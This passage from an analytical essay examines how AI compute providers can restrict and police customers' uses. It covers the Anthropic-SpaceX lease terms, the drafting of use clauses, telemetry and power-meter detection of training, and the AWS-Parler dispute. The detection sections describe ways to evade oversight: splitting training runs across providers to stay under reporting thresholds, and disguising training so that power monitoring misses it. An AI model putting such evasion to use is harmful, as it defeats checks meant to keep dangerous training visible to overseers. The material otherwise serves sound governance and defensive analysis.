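|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | The customer moves, perhaps at a higher price |
| 3, with the other 27 under contract | 3 | The customer loses 40% of what it needs |
| 0 | 0 | The customer must wait or outbid someone |

If a customer needs 5 of the market's 100 units, market share alone would stop it only if the ban covered more than 95% of the market, leaving fewer than 5 units with other suppliers. A ban covering 70% works only while computing is scarce.

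Scarcity may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the 30 units grew to 90 over a year at an even pace, those suppliers would add 5 units a month. If they had already sold 90% of the new capacity, the remaining half a unit a month would fill the customer's 2-unit gap in four months.

The face-recognition company could also pay to move sooner. If it rented from a supplier that adopted the ban, its departure leaves 5 units empty there. An ordinary business renting from one of the other suppliers could move into that space and free its own for the face-recognition company. Both would have the computing they need, and the face-recognition company would have lost some money and time because of the ban. Long take-or-pay contracts would slow the exchange, since the ordinary business might have to pay for both places.

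The type of work matters too. Training a large model usually requires many chips in one place, so 3 free units scattered over several sites may be of little use, but a finished model can run at many sites at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a refused customer can split its work among providers or countries. Heim and colleagues answer that few providers have enough capacity for the most advanced models, and that a developer might have to split a next-generation training run among more than ten providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. This argument doesn't apply to a small company that needs a dozen servers and could switch providers in an afternoon.

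The Daily Stormer soon found another supplier after Cloudflare dropped it. When Cloudflare dropped 8chan, other companies also refused to serve it, and the site stayed largely offline for about three months before returning under a new name. A delay like that could be useful if it gives the police time to stop an attack, but it is much less useful against a business that plans to operate for years.

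Refusing a customer can make matters worse. The Daily Stormer moved from a company that obeyed court orders to one that advertised its indifference to them. If careful compute providers turn away every doubtful customer, those customers will go to careless providers, and investigators may find fewer useful records when something goes wrong. A provider that only wants to avoid taking part in harm can accept this result, but one that wants to prevent harm should consider, before refusing a customer, whether it can do more by keeping the customer under supervision.

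### When each argument is strongest

The case for restriction is strongest when a developer is training a model to design nerve agents. An international treaty bans chemical weapons, so the provider does not have to invent the rule. The developer is the wrongdoer and will not stop on its own. If the training needs a large cluster and the police have given the provider good evidence, refusing to supply the hardware could delay the work considerably and would harm few innocent people.

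The case against restricting uses is strongest when a cloud company wants to stop a rival from selling lawful face recognition to the police. The public is divided over this use, and the provider would profit from the rival's trouble. If the rival runs the product on the same servers as a medical chatbot, cutting off the servers could also leave patients without the chatbot. The police could probably buy similar software from a company with another supplier. In a democracy where legislators can regulate face recognition, they have a better claim to decide than the provider does. The provider has a stronger case for stepping in where the government is using the technology to persecute people and no court will restrain it.

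The use of a general chatbot by criminals to defraud pensioners is an intermediate case. The fraud is plainly illegal, but the developer can stop it with far less damage than the provider can. The provider therefore has good reason to require the developer to act, and to keep the power to limit service if the developer refuses, but little reason to shut down the chatbot because some users have broken the rules. In its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave gave up even the power to limit service.

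## How to write a use restriction

A provider restricting a use has to state its objection in terms that both companies can still apply several years into the contract. The drafter decides what the customer promises, what counts as a breach, who judges whether one has occurred, how long the customer has to fix it, and how far the promise extends to the customer's own customers. Elon Musk, for example, has publicly described a restriction on Anthropic's use of the computing it rents from SpaceX that is so broad a court could hardly apply it. The terms the two companies have described to investors concern money, capacity and termination.

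### Musk's statement and the filed terms

In a May 2026 reply on X, Musk said that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the companies' press release contained no such right, and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

The published passages from Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings contain no clause about harming humanity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes what each company told investors about the agreements, and none of it mentions harm or what the computing is for. The agreements remain private. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits that Anthropic attached to its October prospectus. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom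 and Google, but no agreement with SpaceX. The unfiled text could therefore contain such a clause.

In reply to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, SpaceX said on 1 June that it had not filed the agreements because its business did not substantially depend on them. It said it could easily give the machines to other customers, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". The right to leave therefore helps SpaceX keep the other terms secret, including any clause about harm.

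In June, SpaceX put the price of the deal at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and said notice could be given after three months. By October the deal had grown, and Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice until the initial period ends, which is in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other.

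| | Musk's statement about harm | Terms described in Anthropic's October prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for taking the machines back | Actions by Anthropic's AI that "harm humanity" | None needed |
| Who can use the right | SpaceX | Either company |
| Who judges whether the ground exists | Not stated; presumably SpaceX | Nobody has to |
| Timing | Not stated | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

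The harm clause, if it exists, matters most before January, because SpaceX cannot give notice until then. By giving notice, SpaceX could leave one agreement in early April at the earliest and the other in late May.

In late May, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease followed by a mutual 90-day cancellation right, and said SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became very scarce, as The Next Web reported in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. By July he had promised never to cut off Anthropic's access, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). Large contracts usually state that the signed document is the entire agreement and that only a signed amendment can change it. If SpaceX's contract with Anthropic includes these terms, neither company can rely on Musk's posts.

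### A right to leave without giving a reason

Suppose that in February 2027 SpaceX objects to a new Anthropic product. To use a clause about harming humanity, SpaceX would have to show what Anthropic's AI had done, that people suffered as a result, and that the damage was great enough to be harm to humanity. Anthropic could dispute each of these. SpaceX could instead end the agreement whose initial period had ended by giving 90 days' notice, without seeing Anthropic's data, defining harm or persuading a judge. American courts seldom let the general duty of good faith override an express right to end a contract without cause, although discrimination and competition law still apply.

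Because Anthropic knows that SpaceX can send the notice, a phone call about an unwelcome product might be enough to change Anthropic's plans. The pressure depends on each company's alternatives. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments that are still conditional or open to termination. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, at least eight months after SpaceX can first give notice. But SpaceX also has a lot to lose, because 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

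The right to leave the agreement is a crude use restriction. During the 90-day notice period, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion and could continue the use that SpaceX disliked. Anthropic would then lose every machine under that agreement, including those doing harmless work. The right to leave also doesn't include a list of uses for Anthropic to avoid.

SpaceX can use its 90-day exit right for reasons unrelated to harm. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that SpaceX could end the deal when computing was scarce and offer the machines back at two or three times the price, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the term could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became cheap. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that SpaceX's agreement with Google has the same exit. The term therefore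 looks like SpaceX's usual commercial flexibility rather than a special precaution against Anthropic's AI.

A provider needs a use restriction if it wants to act within days, or to stop one use while the rest of the service continues. If it only wants the freedom to withdraw, it may not need one. The customer may want a restriction too, because the provider may agree in return to leave only for the offences it lists. CoreWeave gave up even the right to terminate for misuse in its contract with OpenAI.

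### What the customer promises

A promise to obey the law is the easiest use restriction to negotiate, because the customer can hardly object to it. But it misses lawful but harmful uses, and it covers trivial offences. Neither a late tax return nor a minor privacy breach in one of the hundred countries where a chatbot has users is a good reason to switch off a data centre. The drafter can exclude trivial cases by limiting the promise to named laws, or to violations that threaten life or serious damage. The clause should also state whether the provider can act on its own belief that the customer broke the law or must wait for a court ruling.

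A list of prohibited uses gives the customer more certainty if the drafter chooses the verbs and exceptions carefully. A rule that says only "no weapons" leaves it unclear whether a customer may translate an arms maker's brochure. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds users of its Claude models, bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons, and separately bans operating software for targeting. Translating the brochure would probably be allowed under that wording. The policy also bans looking for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation, but users may test systems that they own or have permission to test. Without that exception, the policy would ban security testing that makes computers safer.

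A list of permitted uses suits a deal with a narrow purpose. A provider that gives a university a discount for cancer research can reasonably forbid it to use the machines for anything else, and a breach is fairly easy to recognise. Anthropic sells a general model to businesses of every kind, so its lawyers would probably insist on wording broad enough to cover any use. If they accepted a narrower list, SpaceX, a competitor, would learn what Anthropic planned to launch each time Anthropic asked to add a product.

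Duties of conduct require the customer to do something, such as keep a published safety policy, test a model before release or report serious incidents. They suit a provider that cannot see what its customers do, because it can check without reading any prompts that a policy exists or that a report arrived. Anthropic imposes similar duties on its own customers. A business that uses Claude to recommend medical treatment must have a qualified person review the recommendation, and must tell the patient that AI was involved.

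A customer with a contractual duty to keep a safety policy can get around it by weakening the policy. In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses, while keeping a ban on developing weapons. A provider that had relied on the old wording would have lost part of its protection without any breach by OpenAI. The contract can fix the policy as it stood at signing, but then the customer can't improve it without the provider's consent. A better solution is to let the customer change the policy as long as it never falls below a public standard. Suitable wording can be found in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days.

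If every report can lead to termination, a duty to report puts honest customers at greater risk of losing their machines than customers that stay silent. The contract should therefore provide that a timely report is not itself a ground for suspension. Anthropic would also be reluctant to send details of its accidents to SpaceX, which develops rival models, so the reports should go to somebody else.

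### What triggers the clause

A clause can apply because of the customer's purpose, the identity of the user, the scale of the computing or the outcome.

A restriction based on purpose comes closest to what the provider objects to, and it can distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme that uses the same software. But the provider may have to prove the customer's intention from very little evidence. Purposes also change after the work is finished. A developer may train a general model without intending any military use and sell it to an army a year later, and the parties would then argue over whether the training was a prohibited use.

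A user's identity is easier to check. A provider can compare a name with a list, and Anthropic's policy bans giving people access to Claude in violation of its list of supported regions. But such a rule excludes a paediatrician in a banned country and admits a criminal in a permitted one, and front companies can evade it. Anthropic mostly avoids banning whole groups of customers. Its policy does not categorically exclude any industry and focuses on what people do with the model.

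Providers can measure scale better than any other trigger, but it is a poor sign of harm. California's Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SpaceX's Colossus 1 site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and the cluster ran at 40% of its peak speed, it would perform that many operations in about 13 days. A ban on larger training runs would make the site useless for its main purpose. The threshold works better as the trigger for a duty, such as telling an independent reviewer that a large training run has begun.

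An outcome trigger, such as Musk's, covers dangers that nobody foresaw at signing, because it applies however the damage came about. That is attractive in a field where methods change every few months. But the provider can act only after people have suffered, unless the clause also covers threatened harm. Musk's version refers to actions by the AI, so it may not apply when a person uses the AI to commit a crime. "Humanity" could mean everyone alive or any substantial group of people, so it is unclear whether the clause would cover a product that puts a million clerks out of work while making others richer. Numerical thresholds would help, such as those in California's Act, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The parties would still argue over whether the model caused the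 loss.

A use restriction can depend on where the hardware is used. In late 2017, Nvidia added a term to the licence for its consumer graphics drivers that forbids "datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Nvidia sells its chips outright, and the US Supreme Court had held that May, in *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, that a company cannot use its patents to control a product after selling it. But Nvidia's graphics cards need a driver, which it licenses rather than sells, so it could restrict how the cards are used through the driver licence.

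A restriction on where hardware is used is easier to verify than one on what it is used for, at least when a hosting company advertises consumer cards for rent. But Nvidia did not define "data centre", so universities could not tell whether a room full of servers counted. The company said it did not intend to prohibit research below data-centre scale, which left researchers dependent on its goodwill. The restriction steers commercial buyers towards much more expensive chips. It was never a safety rule, and it applies equally to a cancer laboratory and a spammer. The main lesson for compute providers is that a company can still restrict how hardware is used after selling it, through software that the customer needs.

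### Why Anthropic can write a longer list than SpaceX

Anthropic announced the current version of its policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the new details draw on misuse that the company saw over the previous year. State media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The old policy already banned this in several places, but the new one has a single section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake reviews, hidden sponsorship and sites that pretend to be independent so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims.

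Anthropic learned about these tactics because it receives the text that customers send to Claude. The text also lets it apply exceptions that depend on context. Its policy bans tracking people without their consent but allows fraud checks on an account whose holder has agreed to them. The two activities might look identical on SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX copied Anthropic's list into its rental contract, it would have dozens of rules that it could enforce only when a journalist or the police told it about a breach.

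Model developers' policies were less settled in 2024, when a survey by Kevin Klyman of Stanford University found 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Most developers disclosed little about enforcement. Companies have since rewritten their policies, and models have begun to do long tasks on their own. The new version of Anthropic's policy, for example, has rules for AI that controls physical equipment. If a fault could injure someone, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

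That rule is also useful to a compute provider. If SpaceX suspended part of a cluster, a factory robot that depended on Claude should stop safely. A provider that reserves the right to suspend service could require every customer to plan this way for a sudden loss of computing.

### Who decides that a breach occurred

Providers usually prefer to decide for themselves whether a customer has broken a restriction. Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or terminate access "if we suspect" a violation. This is quick and suits a company with too many customers to hold a hearing for each. Acting on a mistaken suspicion inconveniences most users for a few days, but for a customer that pays billions of dollars a month, it could stop a product with millions of users.

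A provider that reserves the decision to itself can still be challenged on it. For terms that depend on one party's satisfaction, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, favors an objective test where practicable: whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. A provider that wants its own honest opinion to be enough should therefore say so expressly in the contract. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse such a term from SpaceX. Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil" three months before his company became its compute provider, and the investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that what mattered was "who's running the provision".

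A court is more neutral but may take years to reach a final judgment. England's construction industry offers a faster model for large contracts. Under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either side of most building contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply at once, though the loser can reopen the matter later in court or arbitration. An AI contract could adopt the same procedure, but it should name the adjudicators in advance, because otherwise either side could make the procedure fail by delaying the choice once a dispute began.

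### Notice and time to cure

A customer that gets a warning can correct a mistake, dismiss an employee or block a user before anyone else loses service. The warning also helps the provider, because a failure to respond is strong evidence that the customer can't or won't control the use. How long the customer should have to respond depends on what it has to do. Anthropic might block one account in minutes but need weeks to retrain a model that gives dangerous answers.

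Giving a customer time to cure a breach does more harm than good when the customer is the wrongdoer. A developer that is building a weapon could use 30 days to finish it or delete the evidence. Some breaches cannot be cured at all. For example, a customer that has published a dangerous model cannot recall every copy. The usual solution is an emergency exception to the notice period, but this can make the notice period worthless if the provider alone decides what counts as an emergency. The exception needs a high threshold, such as a threat to life, and a quick review afterwards.

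### Reaching the customer's customers

A provider can use a flow-down clause to require its customer to copy the restriction into every downstream contract, impose terms "no less strict", or take responsibility for what users do.

Copying the provider's exact words keeps the rule uniform, but a developer that rents from five providers would have to give its customers five slightly different lists. Allowing equivalent terms avoids this. Anthropic's policy already covers people who reach Claude through resellers or other companies' products, so a provider could review it and accept it as sufficient. The provider should allow for changes, because Anthropic revises the policy every year and may agree on different restrictions with some government customers.

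A sensible flow-down clause makes the developer liable for failing to impose the restriction on its users, or for failing to act once it knows of a violation. Making the developer responsible for every violation by a user can produce absurd results. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its usage policy supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33.2 billion. The violations could include unauthorised resale or access from unsupported regions as well as dangerous uses. If each one had put Anthropic in breach of its compute contract, its provider would have had grounds to terminate on almost any day of the year.

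The restriction also gets weaker each time a company passes it on to a customer. SpaceX could sue Anthropic for not passing on a ban, but SpaceX would generally have no claim against an airline that ignored one, and would depend on Anthropic to discover what the airline had done.

### "Harm humanity" rewritten

The draft below replaces Musk's phrase with three prohibited uses. It assumes a customer with reserved capacity and a provider that cannot read the customer's data. Italics mark the words the parties are most likely to dispute.

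1. Prohibited uses. Customer shall not use the Service to (a) *design* or produce a biological or chemical weapon of a kind that an international convention forbids states to develop; (b) disrupt an electricity, water, hospital or telephone network without its operator's permission; or (c) keep running an AI system that Customer *knows* has taken control of other people's computers without permission, except in isolation in order to investigate it.
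2. Users. Customer shall forbid its own customers to do anything listed in clause 1 and require them to forbid theirs. If a user does such a thing, Customer is in breach only if it fails to take *reasonable steps* to stop the user within 24 hours of learning of it.
3. Panel. Three experts whom the parties name at signing, and who have *no financial interest* in either party, shall decide whether Customer is in breach. They may examine Customer's records but shall not show them to Provider. Their decision binds both parties until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise.
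4. Evidence. Provider shall give Customer and the panel specific facts and their source. The panel may permit temporary limits if it finds reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It may find a breach only on clear and convincing evidence.
5. Remedies. (a) Customer has 48 hours from Provider's notice to stop the use or explain why it is lawful under this agreement. (b) If the panel finds reasonable grounds, Provider may limit *the smallest part of the Service* that will stop the suspected use, for up to 28 days. (c) If the panel finds a breach, Provider may suspend that part until Customer shows that the use has stopped, and Customer shall continue to pay. (d) Provider may end the agreement for misuse only if the panel finds that Customer deliberately breached clause 1 or disobeyed the panel.
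6. Emergencies. Provider may suspend the Service before the panel acts if it *reasonably believes* that delay would cost lives. It shall tell the panel at once, and shall restore the Service unless the panel confirms the suspension within 48 hours.

"Clear and convincing" is an American standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The draft requires this standard only for a finding of breach, because a suspension or termination could cost billions of dollars. Weaker evidence is enough for a 28-day limit.

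Suppose the police tell SpaceX that somebody is using Claude to attack a hospital network. SpaceX passes the details to Anthropic, which finds the account and closes it the same afternoon. Anthropic is not in breach, and nobody else loses service. If Anthropic refused to act, the panel could let SpaceX limit part of the cluster within days, whereas under the 90-day exit SpaceX would have to wait three months and then take back every machine.

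The draft covers much less than Musk's phrase. It does not cover pension fraud, mass surveillance, job losses, or a catastrophe that happens in a way the drafter did not foresee. A provider could add a general clause with California's figures for deaths and damage, but this would lead to arguments over causation. The draft leaves out mass surveillance because a panel of technical experts has no special authority to decide where lawful policing ends.

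Several of the italicized words have no safe definition. A scientist may "design" a more infectious virus to test a vaccine. A large company may "know" something because one engineer saw a warning, or because an automated monitor recorded it and nobody looked. "The smallest part of the Service" could be the entire cluster, since a bare-metal provider often can't tell which servers run which customer's requests. Experts with "no financial interest" in Anthropic or SpaceX may be hard to find because developers employ or fund many of the people who understand the models.

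SpaceX's right to leave on 90 days' notice would undermine the whole draft if it stayed in the agreement. SpaceX could give notice right after losing before the panel, or without going to the panel at all. A ban on giving notice because of misuse would do little, since SpaceX does not have to state its reason. A longer notice period, perhaps twelve months, would protect Anthropic better. It would give Anthropic time to find other machines and make the panel the only fast way to stop a harmful use. SpaceX would probably resist, because it asked for the short term. A longer commitment would also weaken one of its arguments for keeping the agreements out of the public record.

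## How to detect a breach and what to do about it

A provider that accuses a customer of misuse needs evidence. A bare-metal provider normally has to look for it without reading the customer's prompts, code or training data. The records it searches instead show the amount and type of computing much more clearly than its purpose.

### Measurements that leave customer data alone

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers often already collected technical data on how customers used the machines, mainly to improve their own service.

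| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, places of login | Who is responsible for the account |
| Number of chips and hours of rental | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and whether the load has the regular rhythm of training |
| Traffic between servers | Whether many machines are working on one job |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether the machines are probably serving outside users |
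| Chip activity and memory use, where the provider collects them | How hard each chip is working |

The provider counts the chips and hours a customer uses, so the customer can hardly falsify those numbers, even though it can give a false name or pay with somebody else's card.

Training and inference usually look different in these records. In training, thousands of chips work in step, repeatedly processing their shares of the data and exchanging results. The chips stay busy for days or months, with heavy traffic between servers and little to the internet. A chatbot's servers exchange data with the internet all day, and their load depends on how many people are asking questions. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training to a large, fairly steady industrial load and attributes the variation in inference to chance.

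### How much computing a customer used

A provider estimates how much computing a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice (their utilisation) and the time they run. For example, a customer might run 10,000 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation, with each chip able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at peak, roughly the speed of an H100.

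10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is about a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's rules for large models begin to apply. The customer would need about 290 days to reach that threshold with the same chips.

The 40% is the least certain number. From billing records alone, the provider knows only that the total cannot exceed 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the figure at full speed. Readings from the chips narrow the range, but a chip can be busy nearly all the time and still perform less than half the operations it could. Power draw also helps, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip.

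A developer could also divide the work among providers. If it rented 10,000 chips from each of three providers in turn, for ten days each, no provider would count more than about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate as well as the total. Each provider would then see a customer computing fast enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, and could ask where the rest of the job was running.

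An estimate of how many operations a customer ran does not show what the computing was for. With 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer could train a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on about 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The developer could instead use the finished model to process about 50 trillion tokens, because training takes roughly three times as much computing per token. The estimate would also be the same whether the training data were court judgments, computer code or the genomes of viruses.

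### Telling training from inference

Researchers can now make this distinction with very little information. In 2022 work cited by Heim and colleagues, classifiers told apart ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000 jobs. Three studies from 2026 address the simpler question of whether a chip or building is being used to train a model at all.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing the work, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. It needs readings that the customer has not altered. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not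 control the server's operating system, but a bare-metal customer installs its own and might be able to change the readings the provider receives.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The easiest moment to recognise was the end of each training cycle, when the chip updates the model's parameters. They tested only one chip, and a provider with 100,000 chips would need many probes.

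A meter on the building's electricity supply would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took at least two readings a second was enough to detect 96% or more of undisguised training runs. The method searches for the training cycle, which repeats about once a second and makes the whole building's power use rise and fall. It gave a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run.

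Operators keep power measurements from large facilities private, so Kimpson and colleagues obtained these results from simulated data. They also list innocent work that could set off the detector, such as a company running a large batch of documents through a finished model. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid could hide real training.

A customer can disguise training, but doing so takes more computing. The most effective disguise tested went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of simulated runs. In a small real experiment, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took 93% more computing.

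These tests are more useful to a government that limits training than to a provider enforcing a use restriction. An AI developer's contract normally allows training, so detecting it does not prove a breach. Detecting training matters if the contract limits large training runs, or if the customer said it would only run finished models. The distinction between training and running finished models may also become less useful, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, because developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, and can adapt existing models more effectively.

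### What encryption and contracts hide

Cloud companies commonly offer encryption for stored data and for data that crosses a network. Encryption in use also protects data while a chip is processing it. The chip works inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and server processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. It makes a contractual right to inspect the customer's data, such as the one in CoreWeave's standard terms, much less useful, though the provider can still count chips and measure power.

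If the customer cooperates, the chip can also produce a signed statement that a developer ran a particular safety test. But Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

A contract can also bar a provider from using physical measurements. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI restricts even performance statistics if they would reveal confidential information. A provider that wants to use power or network readings as evidence should therefore list them in the contract and specify who may see them and how long it will keep them.

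### Declarations, audits and complaints

Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they intend to run, then comparing the declaration with the measurements. Suppose a customer declares a customer-service chatbot, but its chips spend a month steadily training a model. The customer may just be adapting the chatbot to its own support records, but the provider can ask what the training is for.

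A declaration can also help in a dispute, because it is usually easier to prove that a customer gave a false answer than that it intended to build a weapon. The contract should therefore make a deliberately false declaration a breach in itself. Measurements won't expose a false declaration that is consistent with them. For example, a laboratory that declares a vaccine model but trains one to design viruses may use the same number of chips for the same number of days.

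With the customer's permission, an outside auditor can examine material the provider may not see. The auditor can read safety policies, check a sample of account records and interview staff, then tell the provider only whether the customer complied. This suits a customer that competes with its provider. But the auditor sees only the records the customer produces, and if the customer alone chooses and pays the auditor, it has some influence over the result. The two companies can reduce that influence by choosing the auditor together and allowing a few visits at short notice.

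Complaints are often the only evidence of what a customer is using the hardware for, because they come from people who have seen the results. A bank may trace a fraud to a chatbot, or an employee may report a secret project. The provider needs the time, the service and the internet address involved to match a complaint to a customer. Competitors and governments sometimes send false complaints. A customer that develops models can usually check a complaint against its own records.

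### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and 10 of them misuse the service. An automated test catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the service | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not misusing it | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 109 | About 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only about 9 of the 109 flags are correct, or 8%. A provider that suspended every flagged customer would cut off 100 innocent customers to stop 9 guilty ones. A 5% error rate would produce about 500 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high in practice because of the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

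Misuse is rare, so false flags outnumber correct ones and published accuracy figures can mislead. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but more than 60% of the runs in their collection were training. If a provider used an equally accurate test to look for something that one customer in a thousand does, nearly all its flags would be wrong.

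Repeating a test produces more false alarms. A meter that tests for a breach every five minutes runs 288 tests a day, so with a 1% error rate it would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no breach. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by combining the evidence from successive periods and raising an alarm as soon as the combined evidence is strong enough. In their simulations, only 3 of 2,000 days without a breach produced a false alarm.

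A second, independent check also helps a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 guilty customers and only 1 of the 100 innocent ones, though the provider would then miss about 2 of the 10 misusers instead of 1. The two checks must not share a weakness. A company processing documents in bulk could trip both a power meter and a chip monitor, because both respond to the same regular cycle. A complaint or a customer's explanation is more likely to add new information.

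### From a question to termination

Since most flags may be wrong, the provider should start with a step that does little harm to an innocent customer.

Asking a customer to explain its usage takes little effort. Banks ask clients about unusual payments, and a provider can ask why a customer that said it would run a chatbot has spent a month training models. The provider should save its own records first, because asking will alert a customer that has broken the contract. If the police are already investigating, the provider should consult them before contacting the customer.

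If the answer is unsatisfactory, the provider sends a formal notice. It should identify the clause, the facts and their sources, what the customer must stop doing, and the deadline for stopping. If the contract gives the customer time to cure a breach, that time usually runs from the notice, so a vague notice can delay the later steps.

The next step is a partial restriction, if the provider can isolate what it wants to restrict. A managed cloud provider can turn off individual services, as Microsoft did for a unit of the Israeli military in 2025. A bare-metal provider has less precise options. Taking away a tenth of the servers puts pressure on the customer but may not stop the misuse, because the customer decides which work to drop and may keep the forbidden job running. If the concern is a large training run, the provider might instead slow the connections between servers. This would hinder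 a job spread over thousands of chips, while work that fits on one server could continue.

Suspension stops all the customer's work but leaves its data in place, so the provider can restore service if the accusation proves wrong. It is justified when a narrower step has failed or is impossible, or when waiting would endanger lives. The provider should say at the outset what the customer must do to get the service back.

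Termination is for a customer that has deliberately broken a serious rule or refuses to stop a breach. The provider then gives the machines to another customer and eventually deletes the data, so a successful appeal may come too late to restore the service.

### Amazon and Parler

AWS escalated to suspension within weeks when it removed Parler in January 2021. Parler was a social network that claimed 15 million accounts, presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS said it had received reports of posts encouraging violence and had raised them with Parler repeatedly over several weeks. Parler said it first heard of a material breach only hours before it lost the service.

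Supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January. Parler's traffic surged, and the company later acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On 9 January, AWS wrote that Parler "poses a very real risk to public safety" and that it would suspend the account at the end of the next day. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued the next day. According to *Dead end for Parler* in The Christian Science Monitor, Amazon called the suspension a "last resort" in its court filings.

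Parler asked Judge Barbara Rothstein to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. To get the order, Parler generally had to show that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm money could not repair, that refusing the order would hurt it more than granting the order would hurt AWS, and that the order would serve the public. The judge refused on 21 January.

The contract's termination terms settled the first point. Parler relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to cure a material breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend any customer that was in breach. Parler did not deny that its users' posts broke the rules.

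Parler also accused AWS of conspiring to help Twitter, pointing out that Twitter had similar posts and stayed online. But AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended that service, and Parler had no evidence that the two companies had discussed the matter.

The judge accepted that the threat of going out of business can be irreparable harm. She made no finding on whether Parler faced that threat, but noted that Parler had admitted damages could compensate for much of its loss. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content, according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

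By the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones website that depended on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, *Parler loses early legal battle*, 2021). The court never reached a final decision on Parler's claims because Parler later withdrew the federal case (notice of voluntary dismissal, Justia docket, 2021).

AWS's contract allowed suspension, and Parler did not deny the breach. A compute provider might not have these advantages. Anyone could read Parler's posts, so AWS could check the complaints itself, but a compute provider usually can't read what a customer's model tells its users. If CoreWeave suspended OpenAI for misuse, OpenAI could point to a contract that forbids suspension. OpenAI would then start with the stronger argument on the first point, and the interruption to its users would help it on the others.

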